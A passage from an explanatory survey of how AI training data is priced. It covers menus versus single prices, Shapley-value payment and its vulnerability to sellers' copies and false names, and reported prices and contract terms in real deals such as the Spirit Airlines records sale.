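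Suppose half of an AI system's responses are harmful, 20% of a buyer's labels are guesses, and the guessers say "harmful" 30% of the time. The buyer's classifier is then wrong on 10% of all responses, with false alarms on 3% and missed harmful responses on 7%. Clean data would remove these errors, so they are worth 10 percentage points of accuracy to this buyer. Another buyer with the same share of guessed labels, but whose guessers always say "safe", would also be wrong on 10% of responses, but all the errors would be misses.

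The general version covers several other common defects. An automated labelling tool may confuse particular classes, such as wolves and huskies. Labels may be too coarse, such as "dog" with no breed. A buyer may also have pooled records from several annotation firms that label differently.

These differences seem to give the seller a reason to offer different versions of its dataset. A version that mostly corrects false alarms would appeal to one buyer and a version that mostly corrects misses to another. The seller could then charge more for the full dataset without losing buyers who value it less.

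### Why tailored versions fail

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with three buyers. A and B are the two companies from the first section whose safety classifiers are both right 70% of the time but make different mistakes. C would pay more for clean data than either. A makes up 2.5% of the market, B 37.5% and C 60%. The table gives the best menu if buyers could not change how they use their own data. Prices are in units of accuracy, so 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

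| Version | False alarms corrected | Misses corrected | Price | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to A | 20% | 40% | 0.10 | A |
| Tailored to B | 55% | 100% | 0.26 | B |
| Full dataset | 100% | 100% | 0.35 | C |

The seller earns an average of 0.31 per buyer. The cheapest version brings in very little, but it lets the seller earn something from A without lowering the other prices.

The menu fails because buyers can retune their models. The version tailored to B flags every harmful response, so any response it doesn't flag is safe. A buyer that follows the seller's advice and combines this version with its own classifier keeps some of the classifier's false alarms, but it would make no errors if it ignored the classifier and allowed every response the version doesn't flag. A would then have perfect accuracy for 0.26, a net result of 0.74, compared with 0.70 from the version tailored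 to A. B and C can do the same. With this menu, all three would buy the version tailored to B, and revenue would fall to 0.26.

Once buyers can retune, the seller does best by selling only the full dataset, at 0.30. All three buy it, and revenue is 0.30. At a price of 0.35, only C would buy, and revenue would be 0.21. Retuning therefore costs the seller about 3% of its revenue and leaves it with a much simpler product.

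### When one price is best

Huang and colleagues prove that a posted price for fully clean data, meaning a single take-it-or-leave-it price for that one product, is optimal for a broad class of markets. The argument starts with buyers whose own data are useless and who are right only half the time. One may always answer "safe" and another always "harmful", but each can freely switch to the other's answer. The seller can't treat them differently, so they must all gain the same amount from trading.

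A buyer with better data can pretend to have useless data by ignoring its own classifier. Suppose buyers with useless data pay 0.29 and reach an accuracy of 1, for a net result of 0.71. A buyer with 70% accuracy must do at least as well, because it could make the same purchase. It already has 0.70 without buying, so it must gain at least 0.01. The same reasoning gives a minimum gain for every buyer. Let s be the share of cases a buyer gets wrong, which is what clean data are worth to it. Selling clean data at a single price p gives each buyer exactly this minimum, which is s − p, or zero if p exceeds s.

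Therefore, no menu can leave buyers with less than the posted price does if buyers with useless data gain the same amount under both. This makes the posted price the most profitable as long as leaving buyers with less always raises revenue. For that to hold, buyers with both error rates twice as high as any given buyer's must be at least an eighth as common as buyers like that one. The condition fails if the market contains many buyers with good data and very few with poor data. For more than two classes, the permitted drop in frequency depends on the number of ways buyers' data can differ.

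For example, suppose every combination of error rates that leaves a classifier at least 50% accurate is equally common. The condition holds, because doubling the errors leaves the frequency unchanged. At price p, the share of buyers willing to pay is 1 − 4p², so revenue is highest at a price of about 0.29. At that price, everyone buys except the third of the market with the best data.

Without this condition, the seller may gain from offering other versions. But Huang and colleagues show that the seller can replace every version that completely corrects one kind of error with the full dataset, at a suitable price, without losing money. They also give a test for whether a posted price is optimal in a particular market. The results assume a single seller with perfectly clean data, copies that cost nothing to supply, and buyers who know their own error rates and care only about accuracy. They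 may not hold if sellers compete or buyers have different goals.

### Menus for a single decision

The theory behind these results leads to a different conclusion about versions. In *The Design and Price of Information*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2018) study a buyer that already has a view of the case it must decide. For instance, a lender may consult a credit report on one applicant rather than buy records of thousands of past loans to train a scoring model. The lender's private information is its estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay.

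In an example based on theirs, one lender thinks there is a 70% chance that an applicant is sound and would approve the loan. Another thinks the chance is 20% and would refuse. A correct decision is worth 1 to each lender and a wrong one 0. A report that revealed whether the applicant is sound would be worth 0.30 to the first lender and 0.20 to the second, which is each lender's chance of being wrong without it.

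The seller can offer the complete report at 0.30 and a partial report at 0.16. The partial report clears 80% of sound applicants and never clears an unsound one. The cautious lender gains 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 from the partial report, so it is just willing to buy it. The optimistic lender would gain the same amount, so it has no reason to prefer the partial report to the complete one. If the two lenders are equally common, the seller earns 0.23 on average from this menu, compared with at most 0.20 from a single price. If the optimistic lender makes up less than two-sevenths of the market, the seller earns more by selling both lenders the complete report at 0.20.

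The menu still works for lenders because each has one estimate for one applicant, and a lender that leans towards refusal can't choose to lean towards approval before it buys. But a firm that buys training data has not yet seen the cases on which it will use the model, and it can still change how the model answers them. The seller therefore loses its means of telling buyers apart.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the best menu always includes the complete product. With two possible states and two actions, the menu never needs more than one other version. The complete product alone is enough if all buyers would make the same decision without more information, if buyers' estimates are spread fairly smoothly, or if its best price would be the same for buyers who lean either way. *Selling Information* (2018) finds that the best menu can instead contain a continuous range of versions when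 the buyer has many possible actions, such as a lender that can choose any loan size. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (2025) extends the approach to a seller that competes with its buyer, and finds that the seller may do best to withhold information altogether.

A seller that offers a lesser version of its data should not make it by adding random noise. Bergemann and colleagues show that every version on the best menu sometimes rules out at least one possibility with certainty, as the partial credit report does when it clears an applicant. They observe that data brokers already work this way. Equifax, a credit agency, sells versions of a loan-monitoring service that cover different numbers of warning signs. A lender that buys a version with fewer signs may approve a bad loan, but it won't refuse a good one because of a false warning. The advice against noise does not hold where noise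 protects people's privacy or where several buyers compete with one another.

### Buyers who combine versions

Noisy versions also fail because buyers can average them. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller with an accurate sales forecast who sells a version with added noise of variance 1 for 500 and a version with variance 2 for 200. A buyer can get a variance of 1 for 400 by buying the cheaper version twice and averaging the two. To prevent this, the seller must charge at least 250 for the cheaper version. Buyers can also combine partial datasets. If lists of male and female customers cost 1,000 each, nobody will pay 3,000 for the full list.

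The averaging trick works only if each purchase contains fresh noise. If a seller gives every buyer the same noisy file, a second copy adds nothing. But a seller that answers queries online may produce new noise each time, and a buyer can open several accounts to get more answers. Wu and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard in general to find the most profitable menu that buyers can't exploit by combining purchases. They give workable methods for markets with few types of buyer and few actions. They also measure how much revenue a seller could lose by offering only the complete product at one price.

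Retuning and combining both push the seller towards a single price for its best data. A buyer that retunes changes how it uses its own model, while a buyer that combines buys more than the seller intended. Sellers of training data face both, which may help to explain why one price for the whole dataset is attractive even when buyers have very different needs.

### Sellers with contaminated data

None of these results shows how to price the faulty measurements described at the start of this section. *Selling Training Data* assumes that the buyer's records are contaminated and that everyone knows the seller's are clean. In many real sales, the seller's data are contaminated, and the seller knows more than the buyer about how. The seller can then sell both the records and a description of their faults, but the buyer may be unable to verify either.

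No one has yet given an answer to this problem as general as the posted-price result. The auction for accuracy in the previous section handles a seller with a private view of its data's quality, but only when quality is a single number that the buyer can measure from the delivered records. The buyer in the faulty-instrument example would also need to know the bias, which it can't measure without clean data of its own. Even with 5,000 clean samples, it would usually fail to detect the bias.

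A buyer's existing data would also affect which sellers could mislead it. If buyers simply pool the faulty measurements with their own data, the measurements help a buyer with 1,000 clean samples and harm one with 5,000. A menu for such a market would have to account for both sides' private information at once, since the seller doesn't know what data the buyer has and the buyer doesn't know how the fault in the seller's data would affect it.

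In the reverse case, the buyer knows more than the seller. He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, argue that large AI developers can run training experiments to learn how useful a dataset is, while its owner has only a rough idea. Suppose an archive is worth either 100 or 20 to a developer, and its owner believes the chance of 100 is one in ten. Asking for 100 would earn the owner 10 on average, while a price of 20 would always sell, so the owner asks for 20. A developer that tests many such archives can buy those worth 100 for a fifth of their value.

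He and colleagues find that developers do best to offer the same terms for good and bad data, so that their offers reveal nothing about quality, and to pick out the underpriced datasets. In their model, this advantage persists even when testing is expensive or the two sides bargain over the price. They warn that it could discourage people from producing good data. They also find that it is mainly developers aiming for the most capable models who pay more for quality, while data for less ambitious models sells as a commodity.

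Both kinds of ignorance can occur in one sale, as when a bankrupt startup sells its chat logs to a developer. The developer can measure how much the logs add to its model, but it may not discover until after training that a quarter of the messages came from an automated system, which the startup already knew. Economic models that assume a better-informed seller or a better-informed buyer don't describe how the two should split the price.

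## Paying by measured contribution to the model

If a buyer and a seller can't agree on what a dataset is worth before training, they can set the price afterwards. The buyer pays for the improvement in its model, and if several sellers supplied data, each seller's share depends on how much its data added.

In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019) design a market of this kind. In their example, a logistics company wants to forecast demand, and shops sell records of their foot traffic. The company can't tell which shop's records would help, but it knows what better forecasts are worth to it, perhaps $1,000 for each percentage point of accuracy. The market's operator trains a model on the shops' records, charges the company for the improvement, and divides the revenue among the shops. The company receives only forecasts, so it cannot copy or resell the records.

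When sellers are paid by how much their data improve the model, nobody has to state the quality of a dataset in advance, because poor data earn less. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, simulated a market with eight sellers. When one seller corrupted some of its labels, its payment fell by 43% under the Shapley value, the most common rule for dividing the money.

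### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The simplest measure of a dataset's contribution is its leave-one-out value, which is the difference in performance between a model trained on all the data and one trained on all the data except that dataset.

Suppose three sellers offer datasets A, B and C, and A and B are near-copies of each other. The table gives the improvement in a buyer's accuracy, in percentage points, from each combination of datasets.

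| Training data | Improvement |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 12 |
| C alone | 11 |
| A and B | 14 |
| A and C, or B and C | 19 |
| All three | 20 |

Removing A lowers the improvement from 20 to 19, so A's leave-one-out value is 1. B's is also 1, and C's is 6. These values total 8, although the buyer gained 20. A and B together add 9 points to what C provides, but each is valued at only 1 because the other can largely replace it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that two identical datasets would both receive nothing, however useful they were.

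The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, avoids this problem. If the datasets are added to the training data one at a time, each can be credited with the improvement in the model when it is added. A dataset's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
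| A, B, C | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 1 | 7 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The averages add up to 20, so the operator can pay out exactly what the buyer's improvement is worth. For n datasets, the value of dataset i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of the other datasets, |S| is the number of datasets in the group, and v is the improvement from training on a group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

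Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The payments add up to the whole improvement. Two datasets that contribute equally to every group receive equal payments, and a dataset that never changes the result receives nothing. If the model serves two tasks, a dataset's value for both is the sum of its values for each.

### What it costs to compute

Computing an exact Shapley value requires training a model on every combination of datasets. Three datasets require seven models, and twenty require more than a million. Sim and colleagues consider this manageable when a few hospitals train a modest model together, but it is infeasible for a large language model. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), which values the languages in a multilingual model's training text, notes that every combination of languages would require its own pretraining run.

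Operators can sample random orders instead of going through them all. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 orders, trains small stand-in models, and stores the results so that it never trains on the same combination twice. Twenty datasets then need at most 1,280 models. Sampling introduces some error. A's credit in the example ranges from 1 to 12 depending on the order, so an average over 64 random orders is typically off by 0.6, or a tenth of A's value. Operators can also reduce training by stopping early. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes a method that works through each order until new data add almost nothing, then counts the contribution of the remaining data as zero.

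*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) presents a method that needs no retraining. Training changes a model in many small steps, each based on a batch of records. At each step, the method compares the change a record causes with the change that would most reduce the model's errors on a test set. The record gets more credit the more closely the two changes align, and its value is its total credit over all steps. On GPT2-small, a small language model, the basic version took about as long as ordinary training, and a more precise version took about twice as long.

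This method measures how much a dataset helped in one particular training run, whereas the original Shapley value compares models trained with and without the dataset. Two datasets that could replace each other may therefore both receive substantial credit. In the basic version, a record's credit at each step doesn't depend on the other records in the batch, so a copy earns as much as the original. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also points out that the operator must have the test set before training starts, so the operator can't use the method to pay for a benefit discovered later.

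Some shortcuts suit particular stages of training, such as alignment, in which developers train a language model on people's preferences between answers. For this stage, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) trains one model per data source, so twenty sources need twenty models, and uses these models to work out how a model trained on any combination would score. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists substitutes that take less computation, including simple classifiers built on a language model's internal representations and prompting a language model to estimate the values directly. A developer can't easily check such estimates for a large model, because computing the exact figures would require all the retraining that the shortcut avoids.

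### Copies and false names

Shapley values divide payment fairly among the listed datasets, but sellers decide what to list and can list the same data more than once. Agarwal and colleagues consider two sellers with identical data, who each receive half of the payment. If one of them lists its data again under another name, the market operator sees three identical datasets and pays a third for each. The copier now gets two-thirds, and since the model is no better, the extra money comes from the honest seller's share.

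In the example with three datasets, A's owner can also gain by listing A twice, which raises the owner's payment from 6 to 7.8 and lowers B's from 6 to 4.6 and C's from 8 to 7.6. With more listings, one of them is more likely to join early, when there is still a lot to add. With ten listings, A's owner would receive 10.8, close to the 12 it would earn without rivals. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove that listing a dataset a second time never lowers its owner's Shapley payment if each dataset adds less as others join.

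A firm whose data are useful only in combination with another firm's can gain by splitting its data between several names. Suppose two firms hold data that are worthless separately and worth 1 together, so each has a Shapley value of a half and is paid that amount. Burnat and Davidson show that if one firm divides its data between two names, and the model needs all three parts, each name receives a third and the firm gets two-thirds. With k names it gets k/(k + 1). They prove that no rule can pay every listed name its exact Shapley value and also prevent this.

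Charging for each name reduces the profit from using false ones. In this example, a second name brings the firm an extra sixth of the total and a third name only an extra twelfth. A charge of a tenth of the total would therefore leave one false name profitable, and a charge of a fifth would leave none.

### Repairs

Agarwal and colleagues multiply each Shapley value by a factor that shrinks as the dataset becomes more similar to others on the list. Han and colleagues study the Banzhaf value, which averages a dataset's contribution over all groups with equal weight, whereas the Shapley value averages it over all orders. The table shows what A's owner would receive in the example, assuming that A and B are 90% similar and C is unlike either. The similarity factor halves a payment for each exact copy on the list.

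| Listings of A | Shapley | Shapley with similarity penalty | Banzhaf | Banzhaf, scaled up to pay out all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |

The similarity penalty makes copying unprofitable, but it also reduces payments to honest sellers. Even when nobody copies, the owner of B receives 3.2 instead of 6 because its data resemble A's, and the operator pays out only 14.4 of the 20. If A's owner lists its data twice, B's payment drops to 1.3, so a seller willing to lose a little money could list copies to reduce a rival's payment. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out all the revenue and resist copying.

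The Banzhaf value leaves the owner's payment unchanged after one copy and reduces it after more. However, the values don't add up to the total, and an operator who scales them up to pay out everything makes copying profitable again (last column). Burnat and Davidson therefore warn that rescaled Banzhaf values need a separate analysis.

Volume measures score a dataset by how widely its records are spread, without training a model or using a test set. Sim and colleagues note that sellers can raise such scores by duplicating records. Xinyi Xu and colleagues designed a version in 2021 that resists duplication, but Burnat and Davidson point out that it doesn't deal with sellers who split or paraphrase their data. Varied data can also score highly without being useful.

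In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) propose a market where every seller is also a buyer. Every registered name must submit its own task and pay for the improvement it receives. Suppose two hospitals each have a model that is right 60% of the time, and pooling their data would raise this to 80%. Each owes for 20 points of improvement and earns 20 points from its data, so the payments cancel. If one hospital enters again under a second name, it owes for 40 points but earns only about 31. Their proof that copying is never profitable assumes each dataset adds at least as much when others are present, the opposite of the diminishing returns Han and colleagues assume. They describe this condition as sufficient but not necessary, and the two hospitals' data do not meet it. The design suits firms that all want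 a model, but not a publisher that only wants to sell text.

In Burnat and Davidson's version, the operator first groups records that appear to be copies or close variants, using evidence such as matching source labels or similarity scores. It keeps a representative of each group, calculates Shapley values for the groups, and divides each group's payment among the sellers whose records are in it. Extra copies fall into an existing group and add nothing to its value.

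In the simulated market, a seller who copied data across several names increased its payment by 74% under ordinary Shapley values. With grouping, the same seller received 4% less than an honest seller. But a seller who divided its records among three names, with no overlap, still gained about 60%, because nothing in the records linked the names. Only knowing who owned each account removed that gain. An operator could learn this from identity checks or licence records.

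Deciding which records are similar enough to group is also difficult. In tests on photographs, the defence worked at any similarity threshold of 0.90 or higher. On news text, a threshold of 0.95 was too strict, and a seller using altered copies gained 78%. If the threshold is too loose, the operator merges independent sellers, which in one simulation raised a data splitter's gain from 60% to 84%.

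A seller can still gain by using false names if every name in a group gets an equal share of the group's payment. In one test, where the operator wrongly merged many unrelated records, equal shares let a seller multiply its payment by almost 2.5. Dividing the payment in proportion to the number of distinct records from each seller more than halved the effect of the wrong merges.

### Dividing credit and setting prices

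None of these repairs accounts for what the data cost to supply. An operator needs to know these costs to decide whose data to buy, but Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025) show in *From Fairness to Truthfulness* that sellers gain by misstating them when payments are based on leave-one-out or Shapley values.

Suppose a developer wants up to three batches of similar data. The first is worth 60 to it, the second 50 and the third 40. Eve can collect any number of batches for 10 each. Fay can collect only one, for 20. The operator asks for their costs and buys the batches that create the most value after costs. If both report honestly, Eve supplies all three batches.

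The Shapley division pays Eve 120 and Fay 30. Eve spends 30 and keeps 90. If Eve falsely claims that a batch costs her 21, the operator buys one batch from Fay and two from Eve. The developer still gets data worth 150 and Eve still receives 120, but she spends only 20 and keeps 100. The total cost of collection rises from 30 to 40. Leave-one-out would pay Eve 90 in both cases, so the same lie would gain her 10. Both rules credit Eve with the developer's full improvement and ignore what the other sellers spend to provide part of it.

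The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, which extends Vickrey's auction, corrects this by paying a seller the difference that her presence makes to everyone else. Without Eve, the developer would get data worth 60 at a cost of 20 to Fay, a net value of 40. If Eve is honest, the others get 150 at no cost to Fay, so Eve receives 110 and keeps 80. If she claims 21, Fay spends 20, so Eve receives 90 and keeps 70, which is 10 less than if she were honest.

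Fan and colleagues also consider a payment rule by the economist Roger Myerson, which pays a seller her stated cost plus a margin that depends on how much the operator would still have bought at higher prices. They prove that this is the smallest payment that covers each seller's costs and makes honesty her best choice. It equals the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment when the operator can choose any amounts, and in Eve's case both are 110.

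They simulated one buyer and three sellers who estimate an average. Under Shapley payments, a seller with a true cost of 5 did best to claim a cost of 8, which raised the group's total cost by 8%. The seller also did best to exaggerate under leave-one-out payments, although the paper gives the ideal claim as 9 and then uses 6 in the calculation that follows.

To set auction payments, the operator has to work out what would happen without each seller, which requires more training. Sellers who report their costs honestly may still be dishonest about their data. If buyers' valuations are private too, Fan and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee honesty, voluntary participation and the best possible trades without an outside subsidy, much as in the sale of Erika's piano. Rules that secure honesty and voluntary participation without a subsidy can lose almost all the gains from trade.

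### The case for fairness

Auction payments help decide which data to collect, but they are less convincing as a way to share the proceeds from data that already exist. If supplying data costs nothing, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment is the same as leave-one-out, so A and B would receive 1 each, C would receive 6, and the buyer would keep 12 of the 20. A and B could raise their joint payment from 2 to 9 by merging into one seller, without improving the data. Under the Shapley value, they would receive 12 in total as separate sellers and 11.5 as one, so they would have no reason to merge.

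Sim and colleagues argue for fair payments because firms need a reason to join. They say a source should receive more if it contributes more, and less if others already supply similar data. Some payment rules that encourage honest reporting don't do this. For example, the peer prediction method of Yiling Chen and colleagues always pays sources equally when only two take part. In a test with two sources, the Shapley values were 0.098 for the one with 400 records and 0.066 for the one with 300.

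Scoring each source's data separately can also overvalue copied records. In another test, one source held 400 records, a second held 300 different ones, and a third held 250 all copied from the first. Scored separately, the third source came out slightly ahead of the second, at 0.135 to 0.131. By Shapley value, the second source was ahead, at 0.049 to 0.042.

A market can use an auction to choose whom to pay for new data collection and Shapley values to divide the income from an existing pool. Using Shapley values for both gives sellers a reason to inflate their costs.

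### Scoring against a hidden test set

Shapley values alone don't make sellers submit honest data. Sim and colleagues combine them with a score that does. A trusted mediator holds a validation set that no source can see. Everyone agrees on a Bayesian model, meaning one that starts with stated probabilities and updates them as data arrive. The score of any group of sources is

v = log(probability of the hidden set given the group's data) − log(probability of the hidden set before any data).

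The mediator calculates this score for every group and pays each source the Shapley value of the result.

Suppose the hidden set will show which of two explanations is right. The model initially assigns each a probability of 50%, and one source's data raise the first to 80%. If the source submits its data honestly, its score averages 0.19. If it submits three copies, the probability rises to 98% and the average score falls to −0.15. Duplicating records fails for the same reason as in the comparison of drugs A and B.

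The Shapley value also depends on groups that include other sources, so this reasoning isn't enough. Sim and colleagues prove that if the others are honest, an honest source maximises its expected score in every group it could join, and therefore its expected Shapley value. The sources also can't all gain by agreeing on a lie, because Shapley payments add up to the score of the pooled data, and honest data give the highest expected score. In the broker market, by contrast, Ann and Ben could profit from colluding.

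In experiments with four datasets and three sources, one source tried withholding half its data, corrupting its labels, submitting three copies, adding invented records with wrong labels, and blurring its inputs. On average, it earned the highest Shapley value each time by submitting its data honestly. This held even when the agreed model had small errors. But when the hidden set contained enough wrong labels, withholding data or corrupting labels could earn a higher value, because both made the model less certain.

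The proof covers only Bayesian models. Sim and colleagues suggest checking business registration numbers to ensure that each source submits only one dataset, but a seller with several companies could still use false names.

A limited budget weakens the incentive to submit data honestly. Scores have no upper limit, so the mediator has to convert them into money and may need to cap the payments. The conversion rate must be fixed before anyone submits data, since the proof fails if submissions can affect it. A cap can also remove the extra payment for honesty. In one experiment, a source that submitted three copies of its data scored less than an honest one, but both scores were above the cap, so the two sources earned the same amount.

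If the mediator has no validation set, it can hold back part of each source's data and use it to score the other sources. A source's payment must not depend on the part held back from its own data, because the source could then submit data whose two parts predict each other well, whether or not the data are true. This rule preserves honesty but not complete fairness, because two sources that contribute equally may receive different amounts when the mediator scores them on different tests. A dishonest source also does more damage. In the experiments, a source that added mislabelled records spoiled the test for the others and reduced their payments.

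### Who controls the test

A dataset's measured contribution depends on the test used to measure it. Suppose datasets A and B are identical and help a model only with everyday questions, while C helps only with legal ones. If the test is half everyday and half legal questions, and a perfect result is worth 20, the Shapley payments to A, B and C are 5, 5 and 10. If 80% of the questions are everyday ones, the payments are 8, 8 and 4. C's owner then receives 60% less, even though the model and the data are the same.

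Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, study less visible choices in how an operator calculates payments. Shapley values depend on how a model would perform with very little data, and many training methods don't work at that scale. An operator might therefore give small groups of records a score of zero or train a simpler model on them. One widely available software package ignores groups of fewer than five records by default. These choices don't affect the final model, but they can move large amounts of credit between sellers. In the example with three datasets, giving each dataset a score of zero when it is used alone would raise C's payment from 8 to 8.3 and lower A's and B's to 5.8.

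Diehl and Wilson show that a dishonest operator can easily search through defensible settings for one that favours its friends. Even an honest operator has no principle for choosing among these settings. Shapley's conditions guarantee fairness only after someone has chosen the measure of performance. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) recommends checking how much the ranking of records changes with the measure, and finds that for some datasets it changes too much for the values to be reliable.

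Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, found that adding random noise to test records, as an operator might to protect people's privacy, moved Shapley values towards zero. They used models that classify a case by finding the most similar training records, and the noise changed which records those were. Fewer training records kept a positive value. Where payment depends on measured value, a buyer could therefore lower its bill by adding noise to the test. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that largely restores the original pattern, but it needs reference values from a clean version of the test, which a seller may not have access to.

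A buyer can also submit a misleading test to make the data look less useful. Agarwal and colleagues design their charges so that a buyer gains nothing by misstating what accuracy is worth to it, but they assume that it submits its real task. Ohrimenko and colleagues address this by training a separate model for each buyer. Each model is designed to do well on the task that buyer submitted and badly on the others in the market, so a buyer that submits the wrong task gets a model unsuited to its real one.

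A neutral operator would remove the buyer's temptation, but Tian and colleagues warn that a broker might collude with either side. As a safeguard, the operator could fix the test set and scoring rule before anyone submits data, using the same cryptographic commitments that fix a seller's data in advance. After paying, it would reveal both so that sellers could check the calculation. The operator would need a new test set for the next sale, because sellers could tailor their data to the old one.

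## How actual data deals handle quality

Few buyers pay according to how much a dataset improves their model. In most public deals, the buyer and seller agree on a fixed sum before training starts.

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) collects 73 publicly known deals for AI training data. Only 16 have a public price, and these total $677.3 million. Six deals share revenue with the people who created the data, but only one of these has a public figure, $2,500. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals, and news was the most common kind of data. The collection leaves out private deals and leans towards large, English-language and American ones.

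In their 2025 catalogue of 24 major deals, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that only seven paid the original creators. Sellers charge per book, track or minute of video, sell a licence to a whole collection for a fixed fee, or produce new data to order. The newspaper Le Monde is an exception among news publishers because it gives its journalists 25% of its AI revenue.

Both studies come from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Oala works at Brickroad, a data-market company, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas both work at Open Data Labs. Kazlauskas also runs Vana, a startup that pools personal data from more than a million people and typically pays each a few dollars, according to Quartz. Companies like these would gain if more creators joined the market. The studies' counts rest on public announcements, which others can check, but their proposals for reform warrant more caution.

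### What buyers pay

The table gives reported prices for different kinds of data. The first six rows come from Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. The figures for training tasks come from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in that trade around the start of 2026 for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The startup prices come from heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, which cites a Forbes report. The Spirit price comes from court filings that PPC Land (2026) describes.

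| Data | Reported price | Form of payment |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins books, 2024 | $5,000 per title, half of it to the author | Per book |
| Independent music, 2024 | €0.30 to €2 per track | Per track |
| Unpublished video, 2025 | $1 to $4 per minute | Per minute |
| Freepik stock images, 2024 | 2 to 4 cents per image | Per image |
| News Corp journalism, 2024 | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services | Fixed licence fee |
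| Reddit posts, 2024 | About $60 million a year | Recurring licence fee |
| Practice tasks for AI agents, around the start of 2026 | Mostly $200 to $2,000 per task | Made to order |
| Internal records of a defunct startup, 2026 | Typically $10,000 to $100,000 | One-off sale |
| Internal records of Spirit Airlines, 2026 | $10 million | One-off sale by auction |

Buyers who pay per book or per minute are paying for quantity, so a seller earns as much from a weak title as from a strong one. Quality can still affect which items the buyer chooses and the price of one collection compared with another. Archives from healthcare and financial companies, for example, fetch particularly high prices, according to heise online.

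Many sellers make more than one deal. Quartz reports that the academic publisher Wiley earned $23 million from one AI deal and $21 million from a second. Most licences let the owner sell the same data to others, and exclusivity costs extra. Two founders who sell practice tasks each told Barber and Denain, independently, that an exclusive deal costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

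### Selling a company's records

The trade in companies' internal records grew quickly in 2026. The broker Protege handled at least $100 million in data sales, up from $30 million the year before, according to Financial News (2026), which cites The Information. Protege also helps companies judge whether their records are fit to sell.

Offers and completed sales differ widely. Brokers pitched companies one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million, according to Newsroom America's summary of the WIRED report. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the records of Warmly, a startup about to be acquired, but Warmly's founder refused, 财联社 reports. An offer costs a broker nothing until someone accepts it, so completed sales are better evidence of prices. SimpleClosure, the firm that winds down startups, had earned a little over $1 million from almost 100 archives when Forbes wrote about it in April. That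 is roughly $10,000 each, the bottom of its typical range. By October it had handled more than 150 deals, according to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review report. One founder received about $25,000 for his company's code and expected about $15,000 more for its workspace data.

The largest known sale of this kind is the sale of Spirit Airlines' records. Google won them in a bankruptcy auction in August 2026 with a bid of $10 million, against Mercor's $7.5 million. The lot included about 100 million emails, 500 million Microsoft Teams messages and 30 million lines of code. Even if only the emails and messages had value, Google would have paid less than two cents for each. The bids show how differently two informed buyers can value the same records. One commenter quoted by PPC Land thought the data were worth three to five times what Google paid, and suggested that Mercor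 could have resold them three to five times. The draft contracts allow the buyer to pass the data on if recipients accept the same privacy limits.

### What sellers promise

Contracts for training data are usually confidential, but the bankruptcy put the draft Spirit contracts on the public record. Two vendors' standard terms are also public. Defined.ai's *Data License Agreement* (2022) covers data for speech, language and image models. Scale AI's *Scale Main Services Agreement*, in a version for US government customers, covers labelling and other services.

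| Question | Spirit drafts | Defined.ai | Scale AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the seller promise accurate or complete data? | No | No | No |
| What does it promise about ownership? | That it owns the data and may sell them, until the sale closes | To cover the buyer's losses if a third party sues over intellectual property or data protection | To cover the buyer's losses if a third party claims that Scale's technology infringes US intellectual property |
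| What can a buyer recover for a faulty product? | Only damages for fraud | No refund when the licence ends | A refund of unused fees if the software does not match its documentation and Scale fails to fix it |

All three sellers provide their data "as is" and make no claim about its accuracy. Their buyers therefore have no claim to test after delivery, unlike the buyer in Hu and colleagues' auction.

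The Spirit drafts do contain claims that a buyer could check, such as the archive holding 667,563 IT support tickets and 372,585 changes to the company's code. Like the threshold rule for data pools, these counts don't show whether the records are useful. If records were fabricated, Google might keep a legal claim for fraud, but it would have to prove that Spirit had deceived it and then collect from a bankrupt company. If the messages were genuine but useless, Google would have no claim.

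Google and Spirit also signed a confidentiality agreement in June, before the auction. Such an agreement can ease Arrow's disclosure paradox, though it works best when the buyer could pay damages for breaking it.

Defined.ai is liable only for direct damages that the customer can prove, and its total liability cannot exceed what the customer has paid. A customer that ends the contract because of a serious breach gets no automatic refund. The licence also forbids customers to investigate the "methods used to compile the Data". Read literally, this would stop a buyer from working out whether a language model had written supposedly human text. Only Defined.ai has a right of audit, which lets it inspect the customer's records to check what the customer owes.

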